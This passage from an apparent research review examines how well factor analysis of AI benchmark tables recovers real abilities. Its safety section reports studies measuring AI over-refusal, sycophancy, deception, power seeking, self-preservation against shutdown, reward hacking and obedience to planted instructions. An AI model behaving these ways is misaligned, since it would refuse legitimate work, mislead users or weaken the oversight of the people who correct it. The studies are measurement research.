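Zhu tested whether three factors predict withheld scores on four economic benchmarks better than the plain average of the other 11 benchmarks does. With ridge regression, the average explained 77% of the variance in the withheld scores and the three factors explained 81%. Timing and scale alone explained at most 46%. In units where each benchmark has a variance of one, the factors' squared error was 0.037 lower than the average's, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Keeping only one configuration of each model gave almost the same reduction (0.038). The factors clearly improved predictions for three of the four economic benchmarks, but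 the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain.

This is consistent with the finding of no separate economic factor. The improvement was slightly larger on average for the other eight benchmarks (0.048), so the extra information is not specific to economic work. A small factor can also improve predictions even if parallel analysis misses it.

Part of the gain could arise even with a single factor, because a plain average gives noisy benchmarks too much weight. If one factor explained 91% of the variance in eight of the 11 predictors and 50% in the other three, using the best weights instead of equal ones would lower the squared error by about 0.01 for a target with 91% of its variance explained by the factor. Related benchmarks may account for more of the gain. The table includes two versions of Terminal-Bench and two τ-Bench tests, and a factor can give extra weight to a benchmark closely related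 to the target. GDPval has no closely related benchmark in the table, but its error still fell by 0.026.

The advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees. Compared with the plain average, the three factors raised the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. The factors may contain useful information in a form that trees use poorly. Zhu calculated the factor values in a way that removes much of what the factors have in common. A linear regression can easily add the factors back together to recover general ability, but a tree splits on one factor at a time and needs many splits to do the same. Zhu's calculation might also explain why the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in the economic scores, despite carrying most of the shared variance. Running the trees on unrotated factors would test this explanation.

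An evaluator could use the same data to test projected PCA directly, with benchmarks as units. For each withheld economic benchmark, the evaluator would average the scores on the other three economic benchmarks and, separately, on the eight remaining ones. These two averages contain the same information as a projection onto benchmark category. If they predicted the withheld scores better than the best single weighted average, knowing which benchmarks are economic would help find structure beyond general ability. The evaluator would have to assign the difficult version of Terminal-Bench to a category in advance, since its scores resemble those of the economic group.

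## Evidence from safety benchmarks

If models that fail one kind of safety test tend to fail others, the tests share a risk factor, which projection might help measure. Researchers have looked for such a factor in tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias, deception and other behaviours. Some found no common factor, while others found one that explains 60% of the variance. Much of the overlap between the tests reflects general capability.

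### Which safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues carried out the first large study of the overlap between safety and capabilities benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They standardised models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then ran PCA on them. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its standardised scores, weighted by the benchmarks' loadings on the first component. This component explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then oriented every safety metric so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capabilities score.

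| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, according to an AI judge | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about different groups of people | 0.33 |
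| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful play in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. The 12 capability benchmarks typically correlate with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708), so ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow it about as closely as a capability benchmark does. Both test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which takes knowledge. WMDP also tests knowledge, but it counts correct answers against the model, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative because it describes how models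 behave.

Whether a safety benchmark's scores correlate with capability can depend on how it is scored. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. Across chat models, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a pure measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy with safe and unsafe records weighted equally had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of 0.16.

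The low correlations in the table are imprecise. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark only with capability, and did not test whether the safety benchmarks have anything else in common.

### Refusal, truthfulness and other separate factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common factors in eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave eight ability estimates per AI model. They then ran a common-factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 AI models with complete data.

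A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance but fit the data poorly. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.32, and a close fit requires a value below about 0.06. This error measures how far the correlations implied by a factor model differ from the observed ones. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%.

The clearest of the three factors is refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward models for refusing harmful requests, load on one end. OR-Bench-Hard loads on the other because it rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, a fault called over-refusal.

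TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define a truthfulness factor, which has a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness. The name is debatable, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusals. AdvBench and Health-ORSC define a contextual harm factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. This factor may reflect the scoring method instead of a kind of harm, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the suite that score replies by matching text strings. That could explain why AdvBench is not grouped with HarmBench, though both test refusals.

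The evidence for a third factor is also mixed. The version of parallel analysis suited to common-factor analysis kept three factors, but the PCA version kept two. The Bayesian information criterion also favoured two factors in models fitted to individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the finding of at least two factors as the robust conclusion.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of safety. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. They excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or whose rankings depended on answer formatting, and analysed the other 48.

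Benchmarks for the same capability concept ranked models consistently, but those for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were frequently close to zero or negative. The team also predicted held-out answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictions rank a random success above a random failure. Using separate traits raised this probability by 1.2 percentage points for two benchmarks of the same capability concept and by 3.2 points for two of the same safety concept.

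Benchmarks with the same label can test quite different things. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the question is who is strong, after a mention that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed the other bias benchmarks.

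Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal scores are strongly inversely related. Separate traits improved prediction more for this pairing than for any other, by 6.2 points. A single trait that raises one score and lowers the other could also produce this gain, because their shared-trait model assumes that success on both benchmarks rises with the trait. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which allows negative loadings, describes the same pattern with one factor.

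Refusal of harmful requests may behave like a common factor within a single benchmark, even though safety as a whole does not. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found a leading eigenvalue about seven times the next. Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others.

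Tests of AI agents show less agreement. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge, on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and on InjecAgent, which tests whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted. The three benchmarks ranked the models differently, and parallel analysis kept no factor. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 for the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 for all 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so small studies can easily find common factors or trade-offs that aren't there.

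### Studies that found a common factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a strong general factor. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, sycophancy, power seeking and responses to shutdown. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past success as a founder when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

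The mean correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only that one. As in Zhu's capability data, parallel analysis may understate the number of factors. The second eigenvalue was about 2.9, which is larger than the maximum of about 2.1 expected if the variance left by the first component were evenly spread noise.

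Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, but with 24 models, a correlation of −0.11 is too small to interpret in either direction. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a sign that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. However, their rubric gives high scores to models that accept shutdown, so a negative loading would mean the opposite.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found a much weaker factor. It compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests, including tests of deception, factual accuracy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The mean correlation was 0.107, small but clearly above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 in shuffled data. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared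 with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. A factor that affected all the tests equally would need to explain only 11% of the variance to produce that mean correlation, so the 28.2% must also include noise or contrasts between tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained two models almost identically, but for one of them they replaced 5% of the training data with health conversations in which beneficial behaviour was rewarded. On 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks, that model did better on 17 and averaged 11.3 percentage points higher across all 19. Because a change in training on one subject improved many kinds of behaviour, this is stronger evidence of shared tendencies than correlations across finished models. But it doesn't show that the same tendency explains why existing models differ.

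### Why the results differ

Petrova and Burden used one set of methods and one judge for every behaviour, whereas the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had various scoring methods. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how much the scoring method matters. It separated the prompts of five safety benchmarks from their scoring methods and tested 13 models on all 25 combinations. A model's measured rate of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods when the prompts were held fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets when the scoring method was held fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

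A harsher scoring method does not affect correlations if it lowers every model's score equally. But the choice of benchmark and scoring method also changed the rankings, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. Differences between scoring methods can therefore hide a common factor. Using one judge throughout removes those differences, but it can create a false factor if the judge gives some models higher scores for their style in every scenario.

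Petrova and Burden compared their judge, Claude, with human raters on 50 conversations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human ratings. Judges from OpenAI and Google re-marked about 450 conversations, and their scores had correlations of 0.77 and 0.72 with Claude's. Claude did not noticeably favour Claude models. These checks make it unlikely that Claude's scores are arbitrary, but all three AI judges could give higher marks to cautious wording. The human raters also often disagreed with Claude about which faults a response showed, even when they gave it similar marks.

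The choice of behaviours also favours a general factor. Some of the 37 behaviours overlap heavily, such as deception and strategic deception, which have a correlation of 0.93. The set leaves out over-refusal, which moved in the opposite direction to refusal in the other studies. In many scenarios, a model scores well by holding its position under pressure, so the general factor could partly measure resistance to pressure. Fewer of the correlations might have been positive if Petrova and Burden had included several tests in which a model scores well by helping with harmless requests that sound alarming.

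Finally, their models differ greatly in overall quality, with average scores ranging from 2.92 to 4.66. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models, while Meta, Alibaba and Mistral made the bottom nine. Some developers may be better at training both honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, which would produce a common factor across developers even if the two skills were unrelated among any single developer's models. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only OpenAI models, so differences between developers could not have contributed to the weaker factor they found.

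### Noise, several factors and opposite signs

A weak common factor in safety scores can have three causes, and projection helps with only some of them.

One is noise, which can be severe when failures are rare. If a model fails in 2% of 500 trials, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. Suppose ten such tests all measure the same tendency, and the true failure rates of 15 models have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points around 2%. Sampling noise then has about ten times the variance of the real differences between models. The correlation between any two tests would be about 0.09, similar to the mean correlation that Jagadeesh and colleagues found, even though all ten tests measure the same tendency.

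Averaging can recover much of this signal. With ideal noise, the formulas for weak signals imply a correlation with the true tendency of about 0.71 for the plain average of the ten tests and about 0.43 for ordinary PCA's estimate. Projection onto a few suitable characteristics could also help, particularly if the tests did not all respond equally to the tendency.

More trials would show whether noise is the cause. With 2,000 trials per test instead of 500, the correlation in this example would rise from 0.09 to 0.29. An evaluator with existing data could check how closely each test's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials agree. If the two halves agree closely but different tests do not, sampling noise is not the main problem.

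Sampling noise is a poor explanation for many of the weak correlations reported by Desai and colleagues. They used up to 1,000 items per benchmark, and a pass rate near 50% on 1,000 items has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. If the models' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling noise would account for less than 3% of the variance in scores. Noise from the scoring method could still weaken the correlations, because adding items does not remove it.

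The common factor can also be weak because the tests measure several different things. The refusal and truthfulness factors of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are almost unrelated. An equally weighted average of two unrelated factors has a correlation of 0.71 with each, even if both are measured perfectly. Projection may estimate each factor more accurately if the characteristics distinguish the two kinds of test, but there would still be two factors. An evaluator who wants a single safety score has to decide how much each factor should count, which depends on the harms at stake.

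A strong factor can look weak or absent when benchmarks measure it with opposite signs. The sum of a model's standardised HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores has a variance of about 1.9 across models, less than the 3 expected if the benchmarks were unrelated. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the variance to about 7.7 and the mean correlation between the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. After this reversal, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only 25 well-chosen items to reproduce the combined ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

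To recover this factor by projection, an analyst needs a column of ones and a column marking whether the best response to each item is to refuse or to help. Evaluators already know this for most test items. The suite has 5,067 items, so projecting onto these two columns would lower the detection threshold if they explained more than 2% of the squared loadings.

Using the first principal component as a safety score would measure how readily a model refuses, not how safe it is. A model that refused every request would score highest. A useful safety score has to rise both when a model refuses harmful requests and when it answers harmless ones, even though models that do well at one tend to do badly at the other. Such a score measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart. PCA would treat this ability as a minor component because it varies less across models than overall strictness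 does.

### Removing capability from safety scores

Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies account for general ability by adjusting each benchmark for the first principal component of all the benchmarks. This works like date adjustment, with that component in place of release date. It would show whether a model is more truthful than its capability predicts, and whether scores on different safety tests still correlate after the adjustment.

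Petrova and Burden's factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variance. The factor itself explains 60.2% of the variance in the behaviours. If capability affects the behaviours only through this factor, we estimate that adjusting for capability would lower the mean correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.33. With so few models, the correlation with the index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.88, which puts the adjusted mean between 0.13 and 0.49. A common factor would probably remain, but its strength is very uncertain.

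Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment using the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. After this adjustment, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with a separate test of jailbreak resistance. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this supports a factor for harmful compliance rather than for safety in general. The researchers found no remaining link between any of the three main safety benchmarks and success at ordinary agent tasks, but with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62.

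Adjusting for an imperfect measure of capability removes only part of capability's effect on safety scores, and the remainder can look like a safety factor. Suppose two safety tests each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else. If the capability measure correlates at 0.9 with true capability, the two tests will still correlate at 0.25 after adjustment. MMLU and GPQA mostly test knowledge, so they may miss skill at planning and using tools, which agent-safety tests also require.

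Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. If the first component comes from a table with many safety benchmarks, it may contain part of the safety factor the evaluator wants to find. Ren and colleagues avoided this by calculating it from capability benchmarks alone. But the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the adjustment would still remove the benefits of that training.

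Adjusting for capability also increases the share of the variance that is noise. In Ren and colleagues' data, capability explains about 66% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores. If noise accounts for another 10%, it makes up 29% of what remains after adjustment. Projection may therefore be more useful after adjustment than before, if the characteristics predict how the tests respond to the remaining factor.

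Adjusted scores are unsuitable for some decisions. A highly capable model may know less about biological weapons than other models of its ability and still know more than a weaker model. It would look safer than the weaker model on the adjusted WMDP score, although it could give an attacker more help. A regulator deciding whether to allow its release therefore needs the unadjusted score. The adjusted score is more useful to a researcher testing a method for removing dangerous knowledge.

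## Noise that benchmarks and models share

Benchmark scores often share errors unrelated to the skill an evaluator wants to measure. One AI judge may grade ten benchmarks and make similar errors on all of them, or five models may have the same flaws because they were derived from the same parent model. Averaging cancels only errors that differ from benchmark to benchmark, so projected PCA works only if this sharing is limited.

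The theorems of Fan and colleagues allow correlated noise within small clusters of benchmarks, but not across the whole suite. They also limit correlation across models. For a typical score, the absolute noise covariances with all other scores in the table must add up to less than a fixed constant. An error that affects a fixed share of the benchmarks breaks these conditions, because the sum of its covariances grows with the table.

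### How a small correlation limits averaging

Take the earlier example of 100 benchmarks with loadings of 0.1 and a noise variance of one. The factor contributes a variance of 0.01 to a model's average score. Independent noise also contributes 1/100 = 0.01, so the average has a correlation of √(0.01/0.02) = 0.71 with the factor. If the noise in every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of ρ, the noise variance of an average over p benchmarks is instead

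(1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p

With ρ = 0.05, the noise variance is 0.0595, about six times as large, and the correlation with the factor falls to 0.38. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because this variance never drops below 0.05.

| Noise | Correlation with factor, 100 benchmarks | 1,000 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of 0.5 within clusters of five benchmarks | 0.50 | 0.88 |
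| Correlation of 0.05 between all benchmarks | 0.38 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.05 is also hard to notice. With 50 models, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.14.

In this example, the shared noise raises or lowers all of a model's scores together, just as the factor does. The loadings of the two therefore have the same pattern, and neither PCA nor any other method can separate them using the table alone. PCA finds one strong component, and parallel analysis keeps it, but five-sixths of the variance that the benchmarks share is noise. In their 2024 theory of weak factors, Fan and colleagues account for shared noise by dividing a factor's strength by the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is 1 for independent noise and 5.95 here, so a signal strength of 1 counts as 0.17.

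### Answer formats and AI judges

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks rank models alike because they test the same concept or because they score answers the same way. They took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from their larger study and sorted them into three formats: multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by an AI judge. They then regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judge-scored and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer raised the correlation (−0.058).

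SGBench is a refusal benchmark, but its multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-text answers. Similarly, rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

These coefficients may overstate the effect of format, because existing benchmarks do not combine every concept with every format equally often. If most of the judge-scored benchmarks test refusal, some of the 0.526 reflects the difference between refusal and the two capabilities. This is less of a problem for the SGBench result, because the concept stays the same while the format changes.

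Using several judges removes less of the error than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

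n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Averaging the nine judges would therefore leave 46% of one judge's error variance, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. The panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors, and question difficulty explained only 7% of that gap.

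*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result with 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. That panel still outperformed each of its members, while Kohli's did no better than its best judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports higher correlations among 13 judges, 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. But it correlated the judges' scores, not their errors, so these figures include agreement about which answers really are better.

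A judge's errors also favour some models over others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. A judge also underrated models stronger than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. If one judge marks many benchmarks, PCA may find a factor that separates models related to the judge from the rest. The judge will also make the differences between the strongest models look smaller than they are.

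### Noise that follows a chosen characteristic

Projection averages out noise unrelated to the chosen characteristics but keeps noise that varies with them. This problem is specific to projection, and even a sensible characteristic, such as answer format, can cause it.

Suppose an AI judge marks half of the 100 benchmarks and the other half are multiple choice. Scores depend on ability, independent noise and also the model's writing style. Each unit of style raises judge-marked scores by 0.2 points and lowers multiple-choice scores by 0.2. The squared loadings for style add up to 100 × 0.2² = 4, compared with 1 for ability. The plain average still has a 0.71 correlation with ability, because the effects of style cancel when the scores are averaged.

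Now the analyst projects onto two columns, a column of ones and a marker for format. One row of the projected table contains the average, where ability and noise each contribute a variance of 1. The other contains the contrast between the formats, where style contributes 4 and noise contributes 1. Since the contrast varies more, the leading component follows it. On average, that component correlates at 0.89 with style and not at all with ability. Ability is now in the second component, which an analyst looking for a single factor would discard.

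With 50 models, ordinary PCA detects style but not ability, and the test of whether characteristics explain the loadings would not reveal this. Format would explain nearly 60% of the squared loadings that PCA estimates, and about 6% would be enough to pass. A pass would correctly show that format predicts the loadings of the strongest factor, but not whether that factor is a skill or a quirk of marking.

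Leaving format out of the characteristics is safe only if the formats are balanced. If the judge marked 80 of the benchmarks, style would no longer cancel out in the plain average, and the correlation with ability would drop to 0.54. Averaging within each format first and then weighting the two formats equally would raise it to 0.62, still below 0.71, because the 20 multiple-choice benchmarks would then carry half the weight and their noise would affect the result more.

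### Overlapping and leaked questions

Two benchmarks that reuse the same questions share the luck and the marking errors on those questions. If each has 200 questions and they have 100 in common, their sampling noise has a correlation of 0.5. Composite indices overlap in a similar way with the benchmarks they combine. An equal average of ten benchmarks has a noise correlation of 0.32 with each of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include one such index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, among their 133 benchmarks. Such overlaps usually make the common factor look stronger.

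Leaked questions inflate a model's estimated ability, but the ranking of models may not reveal this. Zhu cites a price index for AI services built from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the index's ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998) but moved the index itself by 0.49 log points a year.

### Related models

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies build them. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. For 349 open models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%, and agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture.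 More accurate models also agreed more, whoever built them.

More recent studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was correct, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers may have leaked. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

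These high correlations overstate the problem for factor analysis. Subtracting row means removes errors that affect all the models equally, leaving only the extra similarity between errors of models in the same family. In *SynthAVE*, error correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Removing the part that all the models share would leave a correlation of about (0.53 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.29 within families.

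To see what this does, suppose a table has 50 models in ten families of five, with a noise correlation of 0.5 within families. A benchmark's estimated loading is a weighted average of its scores across models. If the members of each family have similar ability, the estimate is as noisy as one from

50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17

independent models. Standard errors that treat the models as independent would be too small by a factor of about 1.7. With the correlation of 0.29, the 50 models would count as about 23. The loss is smaller if ability varies widely within families.

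Projection over benchmarks shrinks the errors in the estimated abilities, but the errors of related models stay correlated, so a whole family may rank too high or too low. If a family has the same quirk on many benchmarks, the quirk becomes a separate factor.

Public leaderboards can contain large families of related models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family, many of them fine-tuned from one another or made by averaging the weights of several parents. If the noise in their scores had a correlation of 0.5 between models, the 143 would count as about two independent models.

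Model families also span companies, because developers train models on the outputs of other developers' models, which is called distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) studied two models that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1. Their answers had moved closer to R1's, and so had those of twelve models that other groups later built from them. This is evidence that the models share a style, though not that they share errors. A judge that rewards the style would still add correlated noise to their scores.

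The most closely related entries in a benchmark table are different settings of the same model. Keeping one configuration per model shrank Zhu's main table only from 96 entries to 89, yet the leading factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. The duplicates may have strengthened the smaller factors, but the share is also unstable. Without removing any duplicates, it rose to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores and to 91.8% with log-odds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that near-copies can have the opposite effect, making a table appear to need fewer factors than it does.

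### Missing scores

Developers and evaluators choose which models to test on which benchmarks, and they favor popular models and benchmarks. Before Zeng and Papailiopoulos cleaned their table, it covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks but contained only 7.6% of the possible scores. Expensive benchmarks are missing the most scores. Of the 548 configurations in Zhu's data, 513 had a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but only 112 had one on τ³-Banking.

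Keeping only complete rows and columns leaves a small table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 42 models with complete scores on a set of four benchmarks, but only 11 for a set of seven. The way models are selected into such a table can also create factors. Suppose skill at maths and skill at coding were unrelated, and developers submitted only the half of their models with the higher combined skill. The two skills would have a correlation of −0.47 among the submitted models, because a model weak at one had to be strong at the other to be submitted. PCA would then find a contrast between maths and coding that does not exist among all models.

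Selective reporting inflates scores. If a developer runs two equivalent tests, each with a standard error of 3.5 points, and publishes the better result, the published score is too high by about two points on average. A developer that regularly does this inflates the published scores of all its models.

Missing scores also distort the first step of projected PCA, which is to subtract each row's mean. If evaluators run a hard benchmark only on models that average two units above the general level of ability, a model one unit above that level will score below the row mean and look weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this by estimating difficulty and capability together, but its method relies on the assumption of a single factor. The paper also warns that this method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

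Filling the gaps with predictions from a factor model makes the factor appear to explain more variance than it does. Suppose one factor explains half the variance of every benchmark, and 23.3% of the scores are known, as in the cleaned table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Even with perfect estimates of the factor, the filled-in scores would contain no noise, so the factor would appear to explain 0.5/(0.5 + 0.233 × 0.5) = 81% of the variance in the completed table instead of 50%.

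Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked their first factor, general ability, against this problem. All 133 benchmarks loaded on it with the same sign in the completed table. When they used only the scores that developers and leaderboards had reported, 131 still correlated positively with it. General ability is therefore not a product of the filling. The same check would be more informative for their second factor, which is weaker and so depends more on how the gaps were filled.

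### Checks and remedies

| Problem | Likely error | Check | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared format or judge | A false factor, or an inflated one | See whether loadings split by format or judge | Test each concept in several formats and with several judges | Judges share errors, and a new format may test a different skill |
| Overlapping questions | Common factor looks too strong | Search for repeated questions and composite scores | Keep one version of each benchmark | Reworded copies are hard to find |
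| Leaked questions | Affected models rank too high | Compare scores on old and newly written questions | Replace the leaked questions | New questions may differ in difficulty |
| Related models | False precision, or a factor that separates families | Resample whole families | Model the correlation within families | Some relationships are secret |
| Several settings of one model | False precision, or too few factors | Repeat the analysis without duplicates | Keep one entry per model | The choice of setting can affect the result |
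| Missing scores | False contrasts, or too much shared variance | Hide known scores in the same pattern as the real gaps | Fit the factors to observed scores only | Cannot correct for results that developers hide because they are bad |

To resample by family, the analyst draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the models in each family drawn, repeats the analysis and records how much the result varies. Desai and colleagues did this with the 31 families in their data. Resampling by family can also expose a false factor. With ten families, any one family is absent from about 35% of the resamples, so a component that describes only that family's quirks should disappear from those. Resampling corrects the stated uncertainty but doesn't remove any bias that shared noise introduced into the estimate.

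The analyst also has to know which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Distilled models are also hard to group, because a Qwen model trained on R1's answers belongs to two families at once.

Keeping one entry per model is simpler, but it requires a rule for choosing the entry. Zhu kept the setting with the highest overall index, which favours settings that scored well partly by chance. A rule that ignores the scores, such as always using the developer's default setting, avoids this.

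Crossing formats with concepts means testing every concept in every format, which lets researchers separate differences between formats that recur across concepts from differences between the concepts. But five concepts and three formats require 15 tests, and some combinations make little sense. Choosing the safest reply from a list is a different task from refusing a harmful request, so SGBench's two versions may differ in what they measure as well as in how they score it.

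A test of how a method handles missing scores should hide known scores in a pattern that resembles the real gaps. If the real table has no agent scores for older models, hiding scores at random makes the test too easy. Zhu planned two analyses of how missing scores affected the results, but postponed them.

A block-correlated noise model allows noise to correlate within known groups of benchmarks, such as those marked by the same judge. It estimates these correlations together with the factors and gives less weight to redundant scores. With 40 benchmarks in four equal groups, one correlation per group adds four unknowns, whereas a separate correlation for every pair within a group adds 180, too many for a table of 50 AI models. The method also needs groups that don't exactly match the sets of benchmarks that measure each factor. If one judge marks all the deception tests and nothing else,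 a tendency to deceive and a quirk of the judge produce identical correlations. The evaluator then has to mark some of those tests in another way to separate the two effects.

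## Scores and factors that change over time

Projected PCA assumes that the factors and noise are stationary, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in every column of the score matrix. Analysts of stock returns can roughly satisfy this assumption by using only a few months of data. In a benchmark table, however, the columns are AI models in order of release, and newer models are usually better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), while the ten most capable models in its data were within about 0.2 units of one another. A model's expected capability therefore depends heavily on its release date, so no single distribution fits the whole table.

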